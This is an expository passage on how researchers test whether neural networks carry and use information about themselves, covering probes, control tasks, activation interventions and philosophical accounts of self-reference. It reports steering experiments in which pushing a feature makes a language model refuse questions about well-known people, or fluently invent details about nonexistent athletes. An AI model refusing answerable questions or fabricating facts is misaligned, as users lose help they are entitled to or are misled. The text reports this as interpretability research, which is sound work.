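Researchers can also supply a memory instead of erasing one. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), networks that started with a blank memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, while those given a memory copied from a network that had already settled took about 50. The copied memory clearly contained useful information, but this could as easily be the location of a target as a fact about the network.

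### Do insects predict the effects of their own movements?

Biologists have a similar problem with insects. A forward model takes a motor command and predicts what the animal will sense as a result. Webb (2004), in *Neural mechanisms for prediction*, asks whether insects have forward models or whether something simpler would explain the same observations.

The best example is the cricket. A male sings by closing his wings, and each burst of sound could dull his own hearing. While he sings, an inhibitory current reduces the response of his auditory neurons. Poulet and Hedwig removed one wing from singing males, so that the movements made no sound, and played external sounds to them. An auditory neuron still responded less during the singing movements, so the sound of the song could not be the cause. The suppression was also timed to coincide with the neuron's response to each burst.

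The timing of the inhibition looks like prediction, but the inhibitory current does not grow with the size of the wing movement. A forward model should predict different sounds for different movements. A gate that closes at set times would explain the timing just as well.

In cockroaches, movement affects sensation by several routes. During flight, some wind-sensitive neurons become much less responsive, partly because the insect's posture pinches a nerve. Others fire in rhythm with the wingbeat because the sensory organs move, the wings make wind, and the centre that drives the wings sends these neurons a signal. Only that signal is an internal link from command to sensation, but someone who recorded the neurons alone might mistake all of these effects for prediction.

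Webb therefore looks for a signal that affects the particular sensation the movement causes, matches that sensation in size and timing, which takes nontrivial calculation from the command, and adapts when the link between movement and sensation changes. The last two criteria apply directly to robots. If a motor drops to 80% of its strength, a forward model that has adapted should predict 80% of the usual effect from the same command, while a gate would keep suppressing the same input at the same moments.

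She also notes that even simple feedback can be described as prediction, because the target is, in a sense, a forecast of where the command will lead. She replies that copying the target doesn't work out a prediction from the command. By this standard the integrator has no forward model, because its "prediction" is r whatever the strength of the motor.

Webb admits that there is no sharp boundary between a gate and a full simulation. A table that pairs each command with an expected sensation could in principle replace a detailed model, and real predictors probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. An experiment can measure how many changes in the body the prediction adjusts to.

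### How far behaviour can go

Behaviour alone, without a probe, can show that something inside a controller affects its commands. When the vehicle's target changes from 1 to 2, its speed is 1 and its last command was 1.25, whether the motor is weak or there is a headwind. Suppose the controller reliably sends 2.5 in one case and 2.25 in the other. Its present inputs are identical, so something inside it must differ between the two cases and affect the command. This conclusion depends entirely on matching the inputs well, which is much harder with a walking robot than with a vehicle modelled by one equation.

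However, the test doesn't show where the difference is or what form it takes. The controller might store an estimate of b, or it might keep a log of recent commands and speeds and work out the answer again each time. Either is possible in LocoFormer, which can use up to about 18 seconds of its past. A low b may also be caused by something other than the motor, such as wheels slipping on a wet floor.

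A system can also fail the test even though it has the information it needs. Cosmos-Policy predicts what the camera will show, and where the robot will be, at the end of each batch of commands. When Zhang and colleagues halved the arm's response to commands, it covered only half the predicted distance, and the policy's commands continued to fall short. Its own predictions were enough to reveal the fault, since the mismatch between predicted and actual outcomes distinguished most kinds of altered arm from a normal one almost perfectly.

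## Reading self-related information out of the activations

A network can have information about itself that never affects what it does, and behavioural tests will miss it. Researchers look for such information with probes. Probes are easy to train and often score well, so most of the effort goes into working out why a particular probe does.

### Training a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to test the claim that a four-legged robot's policy keeps a record of whether its left hind leg is weak. The experimenter freezes the policy's weights and runs the robot through a few hundred simulated episodes, with that leg weakened in half of them. At every step, the experimenter saves the activations from the part of the network said to hold the record, along with a label from the simulator, "weak" or "sound".

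The data then has to be split into training and test sets, and all the steps of an episode should go into the same set. Successive steps of a walk are nearly identical, so a probe trained on some steps of an episode and tested on others can score well just by recognising the episode. *ALER* (2026), which probes the memory of a reinforcement-learning agent, uses 75% of the episodes for training and the rest for testing. It also rescales the activations using only the training episodes, so that no information from the test episodes leaks into training.

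The simplest probe is linear:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at one step, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the leg is weak. Training adjusts only w and b, not the policy. The experimenter then checks how well the probe does on the test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues used data from a million steps to build the collision probe for their blind agents this way.

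### Scoring a probe when the state is rare

Accuracy is the share of test steps that the probe gets right, and it is misleading when one of the states is rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 test steps and 50 of them end in a collision. A probe that always predicts "no collision" is 95% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies for the two states.

| Probe | "Collision" steps right (of 50) | "No collision" steps right (of 950) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
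|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no collision" | 0 | 950 | 95% | 50% |
| Trained and tested on the real labels | 40 | 855 | 89.5% | 85% |
| Trained and tested on random labels | 15 | 855 | 87% | 60% |

To make the random labels, the experimenter marks each patch of floor "collision" or "no collision" at random, keeps the marks the same in every episode, and makes "collision" as common as it is in the real labels. A probe can beat chance on these labels only by decoding the agent's position and memorising the mark for each patch. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the matched random labels. In this example, it is 2.5 points with raw accuracy and 25 points with balanced accuracy.

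The blind agents' collision probe was 98% accurate. That would be no better than always predicting "no collision" if only one step in fifty ended in a collision, but collisions are probably much more common because the agents spend most of their time following walls. A plot of the ten most informative memory units is better evidence. In it, the steps fell into four groups: one for collisions, one for successful forward moves, and two for turns.

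### What else could explain a good score

A probe may have memorised its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this using random labels and applied it to probes of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its score on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on the random ones. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy on the real labels.

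If the robot's leg always weakens halfway through an episode, a probe can also do well by reading how much time has passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut in language models, where the chance of success depended on the position in the text. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that reads only position should do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. For the robot, the experimenter could shuffle the labels "weak" and "sound" among episodes at the same step.

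*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but Hewitt and Liang's control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that the score on random labels depends only on the probe. The score fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so it also depends on the activations. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks.

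High selectivity may indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, holds, but it doesn't show that training put the information there. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that had learned to design drug-like molecules, and could easily read chemical properties from its activations. They then probed an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. The probes did about as well on every property, and the scores for drug-likeness differed by less than 0.005. The information was already in the description of the molecule that both networks received, and the random weights preserved it. Random labels can't detect this problem, because they lower a probe's score on both networks alike. An untrained network is an especially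 important control for agents with memory, since even random weights can preserve traces of recent inputs.

An input-only probe is trained on the observations instead of the activations, and shows how much of the information was already in the input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that spatial relations could be predicted better from the words in a caption, ignoring their order, than from any layer of CLIP, a network that matches text with images. For an agent, the experimenter has to decide how much of the past to give the probe. If a probe on the activations beats one given only the current observation, the network has probably retained or computed some of the information. But no probe on the activations could beat a perfect probe given the whole history, because the network computes its activations from that history. Experiments that ask language models about themselves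 need the same control, since the wording of a question may reveal the answer.

The probe may also have learned a shortcut that works only for one body or in one place. For example, a weak leg might give one robot a particular limp, and the probe might detect that limp. Testing the probe on a robot with different legs, or on a different floor, would expose this. If the probe fails there, the information may still be present in another form. *ALER* trained a probe to identify the previous cue an agent had seen. The probe scored 0.52 on episodes with a different interval between cues, but a new probe trained at that interval scored 0.98. The experimenter should therefore retrain the probe before concluding that the information is missing.

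### Linear and non-linear probes

The main argument for linear probes is that they can do very little calculation of their own. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, which is also the first step for each unit in the network's next layer, so whatever the probe can read is readily available to the rest of the network.

But networks can store information in forms that no weighted sum will recover. Suppose two activations have the same sign when the leg is weak and opposite signs when it is sound. Neither activation alone reveals the leg's condition, nor does any weighted sum of the two, but a non-linear probe can learn the rule. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a real example, in which probes predicted the contents of each cell of a grid from the activations of a language model navigating it. A non-linear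 probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe usually found the agent's own cell but often marked neighbouring cells as well, so the information about the agent's position was coarse.

In other networks, it hardly matters whether the probe is linear or non-linear. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes networks where a non-linear probe recovered nothing that a linear one had missed and generally scored a little lower. I would be wary of a claim that rests on a non-linear probe alone unless that probe does badly on random labels, because otherwise the probe itself may have computed what the claim attributes to the network.

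### The blind agents

In their 2023 experiments, Wijmans and colleagues gave the blind agent three ways to move (25 centimetres forward, or a 10° turn left or right) and rewarded it for approaching and reaching the goal. At each step it received the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to the start, its last action, and a signal that it was close to the goal. It reached the goal in 95.1% of trips through unfamiliar houses. Its path efficiency, which compares its path with the shortest one and counts a failed trip as zero, was 62.9%. Simply heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored only 46% on this measure, even when the simulator supplied the better direction to turn.

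Finding the agent's position and heading in its memory would not be evidence of a self-model, because the agent received both as input and a probe could read them from the input alone. Collisions are more interesting because the agent had no touch sensor. A forward move always covers 25 centimetres unless something blocks it, so the network could detect a collision by comparing its new position with its previous one, which is no longer in the input. But an untrained recurrent network might preserve enough of both positions for a probe to make the comparison itself. Wijmans and colleagues tested untrained networks for their map and memory-transplant experiments, but they do not report such a test for collisions.

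The memory also contained information about the agent's past positions. A decoder could estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an error of about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the memory from a different trip. The decoder was less accurate on detours, which the memory seemed to preserve less well.

Another decoder used the agent's final memory to map the building, showing which parts of the floor were free within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Overlap with the true map was measured as the area the two maps share divided by the area they cover together. It averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's memory. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses are usually like. For instance, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

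### The memory transplant

Wijmans and colleagues also copied the first agent's final memory into a second agent with the same design, which then repeated the trip from the start. The second agent had trained with such memories, so it was in effect a probe that output a route. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, and it did about as well on the return trip.

The improvement from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed, because a second agent that started with a blank memory was already more efficient than the first agent. Starting with the copied memory instead of a blank one added 13 points. A memory produced by moving an untrained network along the same path was no better than a blank one, so the benefit depended on what the first agent had learned to store.

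Most of the information that helped the second agent must have been about the building. Knowing whether the first agent had just hit a wall would be of little use to another agent at the opposite end of the route, and the second agent already received its own position from its sensors. The second agent also did more than retrace the first agent's steps. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 55 centimetres on the return trip. These distances are small, but they are consistent with the second agent cutting corners through space the first agent never crossed.

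In a further version, the researchers removed the second agent's position and heading readings. The agent could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres using the copied memory and its own last action, which probably required it to track its own position. But it had trained to navigate without those readings, so the result doesn't show that the first agent tracked its position in the same way.

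### Agents that can see

Sighted agents have less need to remember walls, because they can look at them again, and it is less clear that they keep such maps. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map test on an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network scored higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% to 40.1%) but lower on balanced accuracy (53.1% to 61.8%). They concluded that the evidence was not convincing either way.

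Standard recurrent memories may also be poorly suited to tracking locations relative to a moving agent. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds to remember landmarks while a simulated robot moved. The networks received the robot's exact movements, and at the end they had to give each landmark's category and its location relative to the robot. They recalled the categories well but made large errors in the locations, especially for landmarks seen early on. Their training had directly rewarded accurate locations, so a lack of training pressure can't explain the errors. A modified memory unit did much better on this test and improved long-range navigation by 23.5%.

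*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) reports a more positive result for an agent that could see only a three-by-three patch of its maze. The agent's memory activations correlated strongly with the shapes of its routes. Any agent whose memory helps choose its route would show some of this correlation, with or without a map. The correlation also doesn't distinguish information about the maze from information about the agent's own movements.

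### Why readable information is not enough

The reading on an outdoor thermometer can be decoded from the length of a steel rail or the number of people wearing coats. Both vary with the reading because the temperature affects them and the thermometer, not because the rail or the people use the thermometer.

A probe can read a fact about a network's body from its activations. Harding divides a network into an upstream part that produces the activations and a downstream part that turns them into output. The probe replaces the downstream part, but it is trained to extract one particular variable, which the real downstream layers may ignore or read differently. A network can therefore contain a variable about itself that a probe reads easily but the network hardly uses.

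Even a nearly perfect probe score doesn't show that a network has a self-model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduced a test of LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict what happens in a simple two-room world. A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.9977, where 1 is perfect. But a probe could also identify the weak leg of a robot with only tacit fit, because the weakness affects the joint readings and therefore the activations, even if the policy does nothing to compensate for it.

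## Testing whether the network uses the information

Interventions can show whether a network uses the information a probe can read from its activations. For the robot with a weak leg, the experimenter changes only the activations that seem to encode the leg's strength, and leaves the leg, the floor and the sensors as they are.

### Deleting, replacing and falsifying

The simplest edit is to delete the variable, for example by setting the relevant activations to their average over many episodes or by subtracting the part of them that the probe reads. If the robot then limps, the network may have needed the variable. But most damage to a network makes it perform worse, so a limp is weak evidence that the network used it.

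It is better to replace the activations with those from another episode, because the copied values occurred naturally. If the experimenter copies them from an episode with a sound leg into one with a weak leg, the robot should walk as though the leg were sound. But the copied values also reflect whatever else was true of the other episode, such as the robot's speed or the slope of the floor, so the two episodes have to match in everything but the leg. Harding adds that the experimenter has to assume the network represented the leg correctly in the episode that supplied the values.

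The strongest edit sets the variable to a chosen false value and changes as little else as possible. If the network uses the variable, it should then act as would be correct if that value were true, not just perform worse.

The one-motor vehicle allows exact predictions. With no wind, a controller that tracks its motor's strength b sends the command r/b to reach a target speed r. Suppose the motor is at full strength but the experimenter sets the controller's record to b = 0.8. The command should be 1.25 for a target of 1 and 2.5 for a target of 2, and the vehicle should overshoot by 25% both times until the controller corrects its record. With the record at 0.5, the commands should be 2 and 4. A damaged controller might also miss its targets, but there is no reason to expect it to miss them by these amounts.

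*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) describes a false-value test on agents in a simulated building. Each agent had to fetch one of four ducks that looked identical until the agent was close enough to read their tags. A decoder reported which room each duck was in, according to the agent's memory. The researchers fed the agent a message naming a random room and measured how often it went there next.

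An ordinary decoder always fails this test because its output isn't fed back into the agent. Feeding the output back in barely helped, since the agent's memory already contained the same information. Agents followed the false messages much more often when their memory had been repeatedly reset during training, leaving the message as their only source of that information. Roy and colleagues call the result a self-model. It is an explicit one because they trained the messages to match the true locations of the ducks.

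### Use and error, defined

Harding gives formal versions of these tests. Let h be the activations for one input, Z the variable (here, whether the leg is weak), and g a probe that turns h into a probability for each value of Z. An intervention a changes h into a(h). It counts as a deletion if it makes the probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the probe's probability that the leg is weak falls from 95% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The inequality has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly read Z the way the later layers do, because nobody knows how those layers read it.

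The intervention must also leave every other property Y, such as speed, nearly as it was:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

Here g_Y is a probe for Y, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The network uses its information about Z if a deletion that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way". For instance, a language model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If it uses a record of whether the subject is singular, deleting that record should move both probabilities towards 50%. Switching to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% might also make the output worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used the record.

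To set a chosen value, the experimenter picks target probabilities q and requires the probe to move towards them:

D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

If q assigns probability 1 to a weak leg and the intervention raises the probe's probability of "weak" from 5% to 90%, the divergence falls from 4.3 bits to 0.15. When q matches the truth, the intervention is a correction. By Harding's definition, h misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output in an expected way. For example, if the repaired robot still jumps lopsidedly, and changing its record from "weak" to "sound" straightens the jump, then the old record was wrong and caused the lopsided jump.

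The possibility of error distinguishes a representation from an ordinary cause. A weak leg causes a limp, but only an internal record of the leg can misrepresent how weak it is. If the record could never be inaccurate, calling it a representation would explain nothing that the leg itself did not. A false record also differs from a missing one, because a network with no record of its legs would have no basis for favouring the left leg over the right.

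No experiment fully meets these definitions, because nobody can train every probe or control for every other property. Harding treats the definitions as an ideal that experiments can meet more or less closely. She suggests training several probes for each property and comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size.

### A model procedure: plans in Sokoban

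Studies of self-models could copy the procedure in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network with memory to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no built-in planner, but it updates its memory three times before each move.

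The researchers first used linear probes to look for plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square, yet both did far better than probes that received the board itself.

The researchers then drew the probes' predictions on the board to watch the plans form. The predictions made connected routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but impossible one. The researchers also held the agent still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra memory updates, and the probes became better at predicting its later actions over those updates.

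Finally, they changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could be pushed along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

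| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Damage is a poor explanation for these results, since a damaged agent would be unlikely to solve the puzzle. But the random patterns changed the agent's route surprisingly often. At layer 3 their results varied so much (a standard deviation of 38 points) that at least one of the five must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can send the agent the other way. The layer 3 result for the box's route is more convincing, because random patterns hardly ever changed that route.

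This experiment concerns plans, not the self. The probes predict what will happen on each square of the board, and nobody varied a fact about the agent. The order of the steps and the design of the levels carry over to self-models. A false value is most informative where acting on it leads to different but still competent behaviour.

### Known and unknown names

A similar test exists for a variable that may concern a language model's own knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a model when it reads the name of a basketball player, film, city or song. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

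The researchers searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. In Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1.

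They then deleted and falsified the variable in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model. Before these changes, the model refused some of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write the "unknown" feature, it refused far fewer. When they strengthened that feature, the model declined nearly every question, and it also declined to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Both effects of strengthening a feature fit the false value it supplied, since a model should decline when it lacks facts about a player and answer when it has them.

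The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the network drew on the name when retrieving facts. Both features shifted the model's answer when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew the name, although the "known" feature did so only slightly. Because these effects go beyond refusals, a single learned habit of declining is a less likely explanation. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

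### Confidence in an answer

Being confident in an answer is different from recognising a name. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-way multiple-choice questions, first without an option to decline and then with one (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer was a much stronger predictor of whether it would later decline than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside text. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

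For the intervention, they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. They averaged its activations separately over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 where the preference was weak, then took the difference between the two averages. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference couldn't just be between right and wrong answers. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of new questions, and pushing them towards high confidence cut this to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the pushes had not destroyed its ability to choose among the answers.

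Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because the model declines whenever "decline" is its most probable option and they measured the shift partly by that option's probability. The supposed cause is therefore nearly the same as the result. They also built the direction from the preference for answering over declining, so it may track willingness to answer as much as confidence. Building the direction from questions with no option to decline would give a better test.

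### Knowledge or fame?

Famous names appear more often in training text, so a feature that seems to mark known names might track fame instead. It would then carry information about the world and not about the model.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared twelve models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Probes estimated how familiar each name was from the model's activations before it began its answer. In seven models adapted to Polish, estimated familiarity rose with page views, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the five models without that adaptation, the correlation was never above 0.11, although the probes could still tell real names from invented ones.

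The names were equally famous whichever model processed them, so fame alone can't explain the difference. In two comparisons of models before and after further training on Polish text, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. Familiarity therefore depends on what the model was trained on, which is a fact about the model.

A model can be trained on text about a person and still lack the answer to a question about them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago. He did live there, and the model has a strong association between the two names, so it produces the wrong answer in much the same way as it would a right one. They separated errors that relied on such associations from errors that did not, and tested whether existing methods could tell each type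 from correct answers.

In a Llama model, the methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors with one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Errors with a strong association made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so the model's internal signs of error are less reliable for popular subjects.

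Brzezinka (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*. In four Polish models, activations separated well-known names from obscure real ones almost perfectly, but familiarity and factual reliability changed differently with model size. The self-variable in these experiments is probably how much the model has stored about a name. The experiments don't show that it is knowledge of whether the next answer will be right.

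A model may carry information about familiarity without acting on it. Of the four largest models in the twelve-model study, one from each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. When Brzezinka pushed its activations towards "unfamiliar", refusals about well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up details about their lives. The other three models carried similar information but never declined in 1,600 answers each, so they did not use it to decide whether to answer.

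In the Gemma experiment, the edit acted throughout the answer, whereas the probe had measured familiarity before the answer began. As Brzezinka acknowledges, the result proves that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it this way.

### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can create a combination of activations that the network never produces on its own. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One episode gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If the experimenter takes the first number from one episode and the second from the other, the result can be (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swaps like this leave the natural range for almost any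 shape that range might have, and reports departures from it in three common intervention methods.

Pushing a network's activations can produce values that training has not prepared the later layers for, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the network normally works. Larger pushes make this more likely. Kumaran and colleagues added at most 6% of the activations' overall size. The pushes that produced the extreme refusal rates in Gemma-4 work out to about 13% and 39%, and Ferrando and colleagues used about 200%. In Gemma-4, random pushes as large as the ones that changed refusals made the model write nonsense. They are a poor control, because a model that writes nonsense can't give a recognisable refusal.

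The experimenter can measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones, and check whether smaller edits have proportionately smaller effects. They can also move the edited activations back to the nearest natural ones and repeat the test. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on the unnatural part of the edit. The experimenter should also try the same edit in several situations, because Grant and colleagues constructed a case in which an edit had the expected effect in one context and an unrelated effect in another.

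### Copies that hide use

If a network stores a variable in several places, deleting one copy may change nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the variable. In Roy and colleagues' experiment with the ducks, for example, the agent ignored the message as long as its memory contained the same information. The blind navigation agents raise a similar problem, because they receive their position at every step and could immediately overwrite a false one.

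To check for remaining copies of the variable, the experimenter trains a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe succeeds, the deletion was incomplete. Harding discusses a method that repeats this process, removing whatever each linear probe reads until no linear probe succeeds. A non-linear probe may still find the variable, and each removal may also delete other information. The experimenter should also probe the later layers, in case one of them restores what the edit removed.

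To give the network a false value, the experimenter has to change all the copies together and keep them changed. Bush and colleagues reapplied their "never" patterns at every step for a similar reason, because an agent that can recompute its plan will undo a single edit. If the agent receives the variable as an input, the experimenter would have to falsify the input too, and the test would no longer isolate the internal record.

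### Pathways that are normally idle

An edit can also produce exactly the predicted behaviour by a route the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four activations and three units, in which any positive output means "class A". One unit adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive. The result is never positive for natural inputs, so the unit stays inactive.

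The experimenter takes a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other two units output nothing. The answer changes to A, as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that is never active for a real A. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited activations back among those of class A, the unit's output returned to zero and the answer no longer changed.

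Makelov and colleagues identified a subtler problem in 2023, which could produce a false positive in a test of the robot's leg. Suppose activation x is 1 when the leg is weak and 0 when it is sound, but no later layer uses x. Activation y is always 0, but the robot would push harder with that leg if y rose. A probe that adds x and y identifies the weak leg perfectly. If the experimenter copies the weak-leg value along the probe's direction into a robot with a sound leg, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the robot pushes harder because y has risen. The robot passes the false-value test even though nothing it uses carries information about its leg.

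To catch this, the experimenter can edit x and y separately. Changing x alone has no effect on the robot, and y never varies in ordinary episodes, so the robot uses neither as a record of the leg. In a real network the two parts won't be labelled, so the experimenter has to split the direction into a part that varies naturally and a part that doesn't, then check which later units each part activates. This is easier with simple linear edits than with flexible non-linear ones, which can match any algorithm to a network under certain assumptions.

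## Telling a model of the self from a model of the world

A network can carry and use information that isn't about itself. OpenAI's robot hand stored the size of the cube it was turning, but the cube is not part of the hand. Information that depends on both the system and its surroundings is harder to classify. A robot that brakes for an obstacle two metres ahead needs an internal state that tracks that distance, which depends equally on the positions of the robot and the obstacle. Philosophers disagree about whether such a state represents the individual whose viewpoint it reflects. Their arguments are about people, but they help specify what a test on a network has to detect.

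### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess. He stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

The word "I" is hard to replace in that explanation. If Perry had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in this Safeway" has the same problem, and might not even fit him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved. Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls them essential when no other term would explain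 the action. For the same reason, two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

A machine can have the same problem. Suppose robot 7's controller stores a table with the condition of every robot in a fleet, and the table correctly lists robot 7 as having a weak left hind leg. A probe could read this information from the controller, but it won't help the robot walk better unless something connects robot 7's entry, rather than another robot's, to its motor commands.

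This connection doesn't have to be a symbol for "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) complains that readers thought he claimed people need a sort of mental indexical. When he sees a full mug of beer in front of him, he learns something about himself, that he has a beer within reach. He can then pick it up without any inner word for whose beer it is, because his eyes normally guide his own arm.

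### Concerning something without representing it

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anywhere else and have no name for their country. When one of them says "It is raining", the others know what to do. The remark is about Z-land, because only rain there would make it true, but no part of the remark represents Z-land. Perry calls the unrepresented place an unarticulated constituent. Esnaola argues that some philosophers have misread the paper, and that for Perry such a constituent is still part of what makes the remark true or false.

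If that is right, Harding's criterion that a state could be wrong does not distinguish a model of the self from a model of the world. A robot's state for "obstacle two metres ahead" is wrong if the obstacle is three metres ahead, and an experimenter can cause that error by moving the robot. The state's accuracy depends partly on the robot's position, even though the state may have no part that represents the robot.

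Musholt (2013), in *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content*, makes a similar distinction between implicit self-related information and explicit self-representation. She calls information implicit when it doesn't specify whom it is about, regardless of whether anyone designed it. She explains her reasons in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* on The Brains Blog. Perception tells an animal where it is relative to a tree and what it can do with the tree. Because the animal always perceives from its own viewpoint, also representing whose viewpoint it is would take extra work and bring no benefit.

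Musholt also uses the distinction to explain why some judgements about oneself seem immune to error about whom they concern. Someone who feels that their legs are crossed may be wrong about the position of the legs, but hardly about whose legs they are. According to her, the feeling can't pick out the wrong person because nothing in it picks out a person at all.

Musholt holds that self-related information can guide intentional behaviour without representing the self, according to *Thinking about Oneself*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Showing that a network uses a state in control therefore doesn't settle whether that state represents the self. Musholt also holds that explicit self-representation requires a concept of oneself, but a self-model needs less than that. For a network, it is enough to ask whether the state tracks the system's own properties separately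 from those of its surroundings.

Take a robot three metres along a track, with an obstacle at five metres:

| Change | Distance to obstacle | Robot's position | Obstacle's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| Robot moves back 1 m | 3 m | 2 m | 5 m |
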